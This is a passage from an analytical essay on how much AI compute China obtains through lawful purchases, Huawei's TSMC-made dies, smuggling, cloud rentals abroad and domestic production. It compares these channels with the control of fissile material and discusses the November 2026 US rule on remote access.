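About 86 per cent of this compute reached China after the controls began in October 2022. In the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese companies bought roughly two and a half times as much compute as in the previous two years. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since few companies wanted AI chips in 2020. But China bought most of this stock while the controls were in force, from suppliers that had designed chips to fit the rules, rather than hoarding it beforehand.

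The total also understates what the stock can do. Zakaria, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, thinks an H20 may even beat an H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counts as a full H100 for that purpose, China's lawful purchases come to about 1.7 million chips instead of 463,000.

### Huawei's dies from TSMC

Huawei got much of its supply through front companies that ordered dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and a factory then mounts it beside the chip's memory. American rules have barred TSMC from making dies for Huawei since 2020, but TSMC filled the front companies' orders until the scheme came to light in 2024. The companies have not published a count, and public estimates start at around two million dies.

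Huawei's Ascend 910B contains one die and its 910C contains two. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of the 910B and 650,000 of the 910C, which would take 1.9 million dies. So the TSMC dies could account for most of these chips, although Chinese factories have made some as well.

ChinaTalk estimates Huawei's chips at about 700,000 H100e, 50% more than all lawful foreign purchases, and counts them as domestic production. If TSMC made most of the dies, much of China's apparently domestic compute came from one enforcement failure. Huawei cannot easily get dies from TSMC this way again now that TSMC knows about it. Huawei also still needed high-bandwidth memory for every die, so a stockpile of dies is worth less than the same number of finished chips.

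### Licensed chips, mostly undelivered

The H200 could have added far more to the stock. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD asked for permission to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals cover the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X.

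An H200 counts as about one H100e, so all 879,000 chips together would have nearly tripled China's lawful stock of foreign compute. The Bureau approved all 150,000 chips that Tencent requested but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

Few of these chips seem to have reached mainland China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had been delivered by May 2026, and that an American official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors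 on 17 November that these shipments had stopped, but did not explain why.

The $2.4 billion suggests a ceiling of roughly 96,000 chips delivered, about a ninth of the number licensed. This estimate uses a price of $25,000 per chip, which is about what H100s cost at the manufacturer's price in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. H200s probably cost more.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

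The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, several times what Nvidia has reported in licensed sales to China. Perhaps Nvidia still owns most of them, in which case its halt may keep them where they are. If Chinese companies own them, they need only Beijing's permission, and China could add 600,000 H100e to its stock fairly quickly. Either way, American denial doesn't explain the whole wait, since Washington had agreed to the sales.

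Chinese companies are also legally buying chips that fall below the threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to an October Reuters report carried by CNA. This seems similar to the H20, a weaker chip that the rules permitted and Chinese companies bought in very large quantities.

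### How long a stock keeps its value

A state that acquires 8 kilograms of plutonium can keep it indefinitely, though other parts of a warhead age and need replacing. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has a far longer one.

Chips wear out, and nobody outside China knows how fast the Chinese stock is failing. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out chips from its count. Smuggled chips may have shorter working lives than legal ones, because Nvidia would not service a cluster built from them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair it.

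Wear matters less than two other trends. Falling compute requirements make old chips more useful, while growing training runs leave them further behind the frontier. Suppose that 10 per cent of the chips fail each year, that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the leader's largest run uses five times as much compute each year. A stock that starts at 100 then changes as follows.

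| Years after purchase | Chips still working | Worth for reaching a fixed capability | Worth against the leader's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 270 | 18 |
| 2 | 81 | 730 | 3 |
| 3 | 73 | 1,970 | 0.6 |

The middle column is multiplied by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 each year, and the last by 0.9 / 5 = 0.18. Doubling the failure rate to 20 per cent does not change the conclusion much. It leaves 51 working chips after three years, worth about 1,380 for the fixed capability and 0.4 against the leader. The chips China bought in 2023 are nearly useless for matching the largest American training run of 2026, but they could train a model like the best of 2023 many times over.

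Prices suggest that older chips still have plenty of commercial value. Reuters reported that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, although the chip is now two generations old. The figure is one person's account of an asking price on an unofficial market. It mostly reflects scarcity, as one would expect if denial were working and buyers couldn't get enough better chips.

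An enforcement lapse therefore has different consequences for fissile material and chips. If a state obtains plutonium because inspectors were careless one year, it still has the plutonium decades later. A one-year lapse in chip controls matters less and less in the competition to build frontier models, provided the controls then hold. But companies can use the chips in the meantime to train models whose weights don't wear out.

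### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Any total for smuggled chips is an estimate based on the cases that have come to light. The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China.

Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One method is to count chips as they leave lawful trade (diversion), and the other is to count them as dealers sell them inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two totals should roughly agree.

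For diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | American indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Mixture of court cases and press reports |
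| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up 89 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on two allegations.

Epoch AI then reduces the figures, because some allegations are false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion in servers arrived. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that none did. It also reduces all the estimates by about 20 per cent to account for errors in the reporting.

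It then scales the result up for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that about 25 per cent has been detected. Detection rates for tax evasion (around 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent) influenced this choice. The researchers expect a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender tends to expose earlier shipments too.

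A simplified version of the sum is:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that was real / detection rate

Counting three quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest gives about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the 20 per cent discount. Dividing the discounted figure by 0.25 gives about 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's median estimate for diversion of 530,000.

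The detection rate does most of the work:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI treats this 25 per cent detection rate as very uncertain, giving a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Detection rates for tax evasion and accounting fraud are a loose guide, because neither crime requires moving thousands of heavy servers across a border. Big smuggling schemes are also probably easier to notice than small ones. If the two largest cases made up most of the trade, the 25 per cent rate is too low and the estimated total is too high.

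The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting on their number. It assumed each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the American ban on the H20 led buyers to seek alternatives. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through a single company.

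The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges are 75 dealers and 1,565 chips per dealer, which would mean about 118,000 chips sold in 2024. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would raise the total to roughly 144,000. Over both years, its full resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Reporters saw only a small part of this market. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

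Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging thousands of random draws from each, giving diversion more weight because its cases come with specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is above the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000 because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval.

That narrowing is only partly justified, because the two estimates probably count some of the same chips. Supermicro servers featured in both the American indictment and the *Financial Times* investigation, and a mistake about them would push both estimates in the same direction. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but the lower end of its interval for diversion is 180,000. The lower figure is easier to defend until a court or an official investigation settles the largest cases.

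### The other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. Zakaria at ChinaTalk used that figure and modelled 2025 himself. Epoch AI compares the results:

| | Chips smuggled | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 |
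| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Both years, Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's total in H100e is higher than the sum of 103,000 and 312,000 because Zakaria assumed that most chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, and so counted each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, while CNAS estimates about 67 per cent. For 2025 Epoch AI counts far more of the newer Blackwell chips, which do roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

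The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. New information can also change the estimates substantially. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment appeared in March 2026.

Trade statistics do not provide an independent check on smuggling. Malaysia, where Megaspeed has data centres, imports a great deal of AI hardware. Smuggling chips through the country would raise the import figures, but so would the lawful data centres that companies are building there, including a large cluster in Johor for ByteDance and Oracle. To tell the two apart, somebody has to count the chips in the data centres.

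The estimates can be used to test Amodei's claim that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a manufacturer's price of nearly $18,000 per H100e. At that price, 660,000 H100e would have cost nearly $12 billion over two years. Either Amodei underestimated what smugglers can hide, or the assumption that investigators have seen only a quarter of the trade is too pessimistic.

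### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, its co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers sent most of them on to China.

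Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant.

A defendant has admitted in court that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but the court has not established how many chips reached China. The most specific allegation is that at least $510 million of servers went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. That would be about 29,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion, roughly a fifth of the 141,000 in its list.

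Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference between those two numbers. The missing chips are grounds for suspicion, but the difference alone doesn't prove that they went to China, and nothing has been proven against Megaspeed.

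The official investigation of Megaspeed has been slow. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce (Department of Justice, 2026). In June 2025 Commerce agents inspected the company in Singapore, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Department of Justice has since led a criminal investigation but has announced no charges.

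On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, but did not claim that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

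The estimate is much lower without the weaker claims. The simplified sum comes to about 190,000 H100e if it includes only the $510 million for Supermicro, nothing for Megaspeed and all ten smaller cases. That is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for diversion.

According to the Department of Justice, American officials have charged 17 people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, in six investigations since the second Trump administration began. The charges show that enforcement is happening, but not whether it is catching up with the smuggling. Two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed investigation and the blacklisting. In that time, a smuggled chip goes from the newest generation to the previous one, and its buyer has already used it for the intended work.

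### Smuggled chips and smuggled fissile material

The IAEA runs a database in which governments report nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or that someone has tried to sell. It lists thousands of incidents since 1993, most involving material such as lost industrial sources or contaminated scrap. Roughly twenty confirmed cases of trafficking or similar offences involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, usually grams and occasionally kilograms.

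Known seizures of weapon-usable material, like the smuggling allegations against chip dealers, include only the cases that came to light. Governments report seizures voluntarily, and nobody knows the detection rate. But the quantities differ greatly relative to what a buyer needs. The known seizures mostly fall far short of one significant quantity, while even the low estimates of chip smuggling exceed the roughly 100,000 chips that the largest American training runs used in 2025.

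| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | About 100,000 H100e for a very large training run of 2025 |
| Known or alleged traffic | Mostly grams, a few cases of kilograms | 282,000 H100e |
| Lawful trade to hide in | Very little | Millions of chips a year |
| Effect of one undetected success | A state could skip the wait for its first weapon's material | A somewhat shorter wait |

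Smuggled chips are harder to notice in practice than smuggled uranium, because so many similar servers cross borders lawfully and no agency routinely audits them after the sale. This is true even though the chips take up far more space. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium is a small load, while 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, which need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. IAEA inspectors regularly compare a state's records of its nuclear material with what they measure on site. The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's inventory was the same kind of check, but no agency does this routinely for chips.

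The closest nuclear parallel to chip smuggling is the trade in enrichment equipment, such as the Khan network's sales, because those buyers also used front companies to get industrial machines. The IAEA's figures for trafficked material omit most of that trade, so they make the nuclear controls look tighter than they were.

Smuggling shortens China's wait by ln m / ln g years, the same logarithm used earlier for leaks. Here g is again the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, and m is the factor by which smuggled chips raise China's stock of lawfully imported and domestically produced chips. ChinaTalk's figures for those two sources add up to about 1.37 million H100e.

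| Smuggled compute | Increase in China's stock | Wait shortened if g = 3 | Wait shortened if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 H100e | 21% | 2 months | 1 month |
| 660,000 H100e | 48% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 1.6 million H100e | 117% | 8 months | 3 months |

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling shortened the wait by two to four months. This assumes that all of China's chips are equally useful for the same job, which overstates the usefulness of the H20s and the Huawei chips. Smugglers prefer the best training chips, so smuggled H100s and Blackwells probably shorten the wait for a large new model by more than the table shows, unless the lack of servicing keeps buyers from running them in large clusters.

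## Renting chips abroad through the cloud

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer barred by American rules from buying certain Nvidia chips could rent them remotely from a data centre in Malaysia or Japan, and had good reason to think this was legal. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access gives China more compute than smuggling, lawful imports or domestic production, though this is the least certain of its four estimates.

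The developer signs a contract with a cloud provider, a company that rents out time on its servers. The developer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their code and training text, and train the model on chips abroad. They then copy the finished model home. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive.

In December 2025 Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. That is about 34,000 H100e. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity now under construction in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years.

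### Why earlier rules allowed it

Export controls were written for goods, software and technical know-how that pass from one party to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the Bureau reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or know-how.

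In October 2023 the Bureau extended the chip controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries by covering chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy an H100 without a licence, but the Bureau did not say whether a Singaporean company could buy one and rent it to ByteDance. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, partly because their data centres were serving Chinese customers.

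Even the ban on sales to subsidiaries became unclear after May 2025, when the government announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau restated the ban a year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but told genuine data-centre operators they could keep using the chips they had. Chinese companies may therefore own some of the chips they use abroad.

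The 2023 rule did not stop the rentals, but the Bureau now says the rule covered some of them all along: those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It has asked companies that broke the rule to come forward. National Law Review's article treats the Bureau's claim as a retroactive ban, and the Bureau's conduct supports that reading. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rentals. Congress has not passed the act.

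### Three estimates

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated overseas compute with a simulation that drew thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity. He set ranges for the clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad, the most important being the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered deals. His median estimate was 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

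*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. The lower bound comes from reported rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, subtracting the compute that leading American laboratories use left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers brought this down to 9 million.

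The upper bound is the total capacity available to rent, so China's share would equal it only if no other customer rented anything. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That seems low as a best guess because reporters cannot have found every deal, although some of the reported capacity may not be running yet.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports the institute's figure for remote access as a forecast of a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Both reports appeared in the last weeks of 2026, so they roughly agree about the present.

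To compare the three, the table below sets each against ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China, about 1.82 million H100e including smuggled ones.

| Estimate | Remote compute, H100e | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 36% |
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | 27% |
| Institute for Progress | about 600,000 | nearly 25% |

The last row is calculated backwards from the institute's share, and would change if the institute counted more or fewer chips inside China than ChinaTalk did. The estimates are closer to one another than their stated uncertainty would suggest, perhaps because they all depend on the same few press reports about the same large clusters.

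### Why this channel is the least certain

Analysts can count lawful imports from Nvidia's accounts and learn about smuggling from indictments, but lawful rentals are harder to measure because the contracts are private. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making cloud providers identify their customers, but no such requirement followed. Smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are even harder to track. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching these companies, but could not tell how many of the companies had accepted.

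Counts of smuggled and rented chips can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, rents compute in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). An analyst who assumes that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and also counts the chips it rents out could count some chips twice.

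In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the 1.82 million inside China leaves about 1 million for remote access, which matches Zakaria's median. The match is weak support, because any error in the total becomes an equal error in the remainder. If Corvino's total were 20 per cent too high or too low, remote access could be between about 400,000 and 1.5 million. Corvino says his method involved more guessing than Zakaria's.

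### Can rented chips train large models?

Zakaria thought Chinese companies probably could not use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the time data takes to travel. A reader correctly disputed this in a comment on the article. During training, chips exchange results many times a second, so they need very fast connections to each other, which chips in the same data centre in Johor have. The engineers in China only send instructions and receive reports, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to a run that lasts weeks. Latency would be an obstacle if a company tried to combine chips in Malaysia and China in a single run.

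According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The Hindustan Times says that Chinese companies have built sophisticated operations for training overseas since 2024. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had also developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies could have either rented the chips or smuggled them.

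The reader suggested that China's own limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. These limits would hamper a company that wanted to train on its customers' conversations, but they would not affect the use of public web text or examples generated by other models.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November while the agency was still collecting comments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it gives, or will give, companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the Bureau's speed score summed over all the chips involved. By National Law Review's calculation, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to exceed the limit.

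Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times this limit. A developer within the limit could still rent enough chips for a good deal of research, since Barnett estimated that a team with eight H100s could have developed about half of the published innovations he studied. But a training run that takes 100,000 H100s three months would take 758 H100s about 33 years.

The Bureau tried to anticipate evasion. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot get around the rule by listing a large cluster as several small sites. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that a licence is also required when a customer is not Chinese but is training a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume that the rule restricts them unless it can resolve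 the doubt. A change of use counts as a new transfer, so the rule also applies to chips already installed.

Operators that served Chinese customers above the limit before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau will decide case by case. Operators without a licence after that face "future export restrictions", which would deny them new chips but would not by themselves stop them from using the chips they already have. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the Bureau has not explained what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days end.

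Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The exemptions from the two requirements work differently:

| Case | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Compute used only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that ranks products or videos | Exempt from the data-centre rule if the parties report it to the Bureau |
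| American company importing chips into one of the five countries | No country licence if the supplier reports monthly, but the data-centre rule still applies |
| Data centre inside the United States | Outside the data-centre rule |

The last row may matter most. The chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents them, according to National Law Review's reading of the Bureau's definitions. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep many of them in the United States, and a Chinese company turned away in Johor could ask for the same service in Virginia.

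The recommender exemption may be hard to police. A provider can easily measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but can less easily tell what kind of model the customer is training.

### First effects

The rule has not been in force long enough for its effects to show in China's models. The Hindustan Times expects a painful year for Chinese developers, some of which have already warned of slower training. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and have priority for domestic ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are more vulnerable because they lose money and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors.

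Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, expects middlemen to lease compute in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Large rentals in Japan also need a licence, but Japan is not one of the five countries, so chips can go there without one until somebody discovers who is using them. Enforcement will depend largely on how honestly data centres check their customers and how much host governments help. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

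WilmerHale's lawyers also doubt that the Bureau's legal authority over shipments extends to services. If a court agreed, rentals could resume until Congress acted.

### Enrichment services compared

Nuclear suppliers have long sold a similar service. An electricity company that needs reactor fuel can buy natural uranium and pay an enrichment company, such as URENCO, to raise its share of uranium-235 to the few per cent that most reactors use. URENCO keeps the centrifuges, just as a cloud provider keeps its chips, and the customer gets the enriched uranium without learning how to enrich it.

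A supplier of enriched uranium cannot take back what it has delivered without the customer's help. It can only refuse the next order, which may not affect a customer with spare fuel for years. A cloud provider can cut off a customer the same day, so by this measure rented compute is easier to deny than enriched uranium.

Once the work is finished, a trained model is harder to control than reactor fuel. Fuel is a countable quantity of metal or oxide that international inspectors can check, and a reactor uses it up. The supplier also decides how far to enrich it, so it can sell fuel without selling weapons material, and a customer would need its own centrifuges to enrich the fuel further. A trained model arrives ready to use, and running it does not wear it out. Its owner can copy it, run it on weaker chips at home or use its outputs to train another model. A sudden cut-off in the middle of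 a training run may set a developer back only a little, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can continue from the last one elsewhere.

The American government had one relevant tool, the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on the weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced this control, and the November rule removed it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

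### What renting did to the time bought

The formula used earlier for smuggling, ln m / ln g years, also gives a rough estimate of how much renting shortened China's wait for a given capability. m is the factor by which renting increases China's compute from the 1.82 million H100e inside the country, and g is again the factor by which the compute needed falls each year.

| Rented compute | Increase | Wait shortened if g = 3 | Wait shortened if g = 16 |
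|---|---|---|---|
| 670,000 H100e | 37% | 3 months | 1 month |
| 1.03 million H100e | 56% | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1.8 million H100e | 99% | 8 months | 3 months |

By ChinaTalk's median estimate, renting cut two to five months from the delay that denial caused. The reduction was probably larger for the biggest models, because rented chips are often Blackwells in a single large cluster that Nvidia is allowed to service, whereas the chips counted inside China include many H20s and Huawei chips.

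If the rule ended every rental tomorrow, it would delay the next model by about the same number of months, but it would not affect models that Chinese companies have already trained abroad. The 90-day period also gives those companies a last chance to train more. In that time, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could do as much arithmetic as the largest cluster allowed under the new limit could do in 11 years.

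The rule could have more effect on growth. If the Institute for Progress was right, rented compute was on course to rise within a year from a third to half the size of all China's other compute. If the leader's effective compute grows 30-fold a year, one of the rates used earlier, a follower whose compute stops growing falls nearly six months further behind each year. To avoid this, China's factories would have to replace the lost growth with chips slower than the ones its companies have been renting.

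## Making the denied goods at home

Denial lasts only until the denied state can make enough of the good itself. With fissile material, enough is a fixed quantity, so a state with a working enrichment plant has little further use for a supplier. What counts as enough AI chips depends on what the state wants to do and on how fast everyone else's chips improve. Chinese companies are on course to supply most of the AI chips that Chinese customers buy in 2026, but they make few by world standards, and many of their chips contain foreign parts.

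### From wafer to working chip

A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs an AI chip. A factory called a foundry prints the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. A memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An assembly plant then mounts the logic dies beside the memory on a piece of densely wired silicon. China's assembly companies are strong because foreign chipmakers have sent them this work for decades, so the difficult parts are printing the dies and making the memory.

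China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so its leading foundry, SMIC, uses an older type and builds up the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. In its September 2026 study *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip generation. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030 and thinks China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines before then.

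SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Then there is yield, the share of a factory's output that works. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one:

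yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of the dies for a Huawei phone chip work. The same defect rate would give these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| One die of the Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| One die of the Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 mm² | 18% |
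| Close to the largest die a foundry can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

The 70 per cent is an assumption, so the other figures are not SMIC's real yields, but they help to explain why Huawei made its dies smaller. TSMC reportedly made many of the large dies in the 910C, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The smaller dies reduced performance somewhat. The 950 does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 of 2022, while the 910C does about three quarters as much. This comparison slightly understates the 950's performance, because it can speed up some work by using less precise numbers that the 910C does not support.

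### The memory shortage

Memory is an even tighter limit than printing. China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), planned in late October 2026 to start limited production of HBM3E, the type that earns SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron most of their HBM revenue. According to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard based on unnamed sources, only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's output works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation in tests.

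One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a factory adds each layer successfully 85 per cent of the time, 27 per cent of its eight-layer stacks work (0.85^8). At 95 per cent, 66 per cent work. A fairly modest improvement at each layer can therefore more than double a factory's output of working stacks, so CXMT may be closer to SK Hynix than you would guess from their raw yields.

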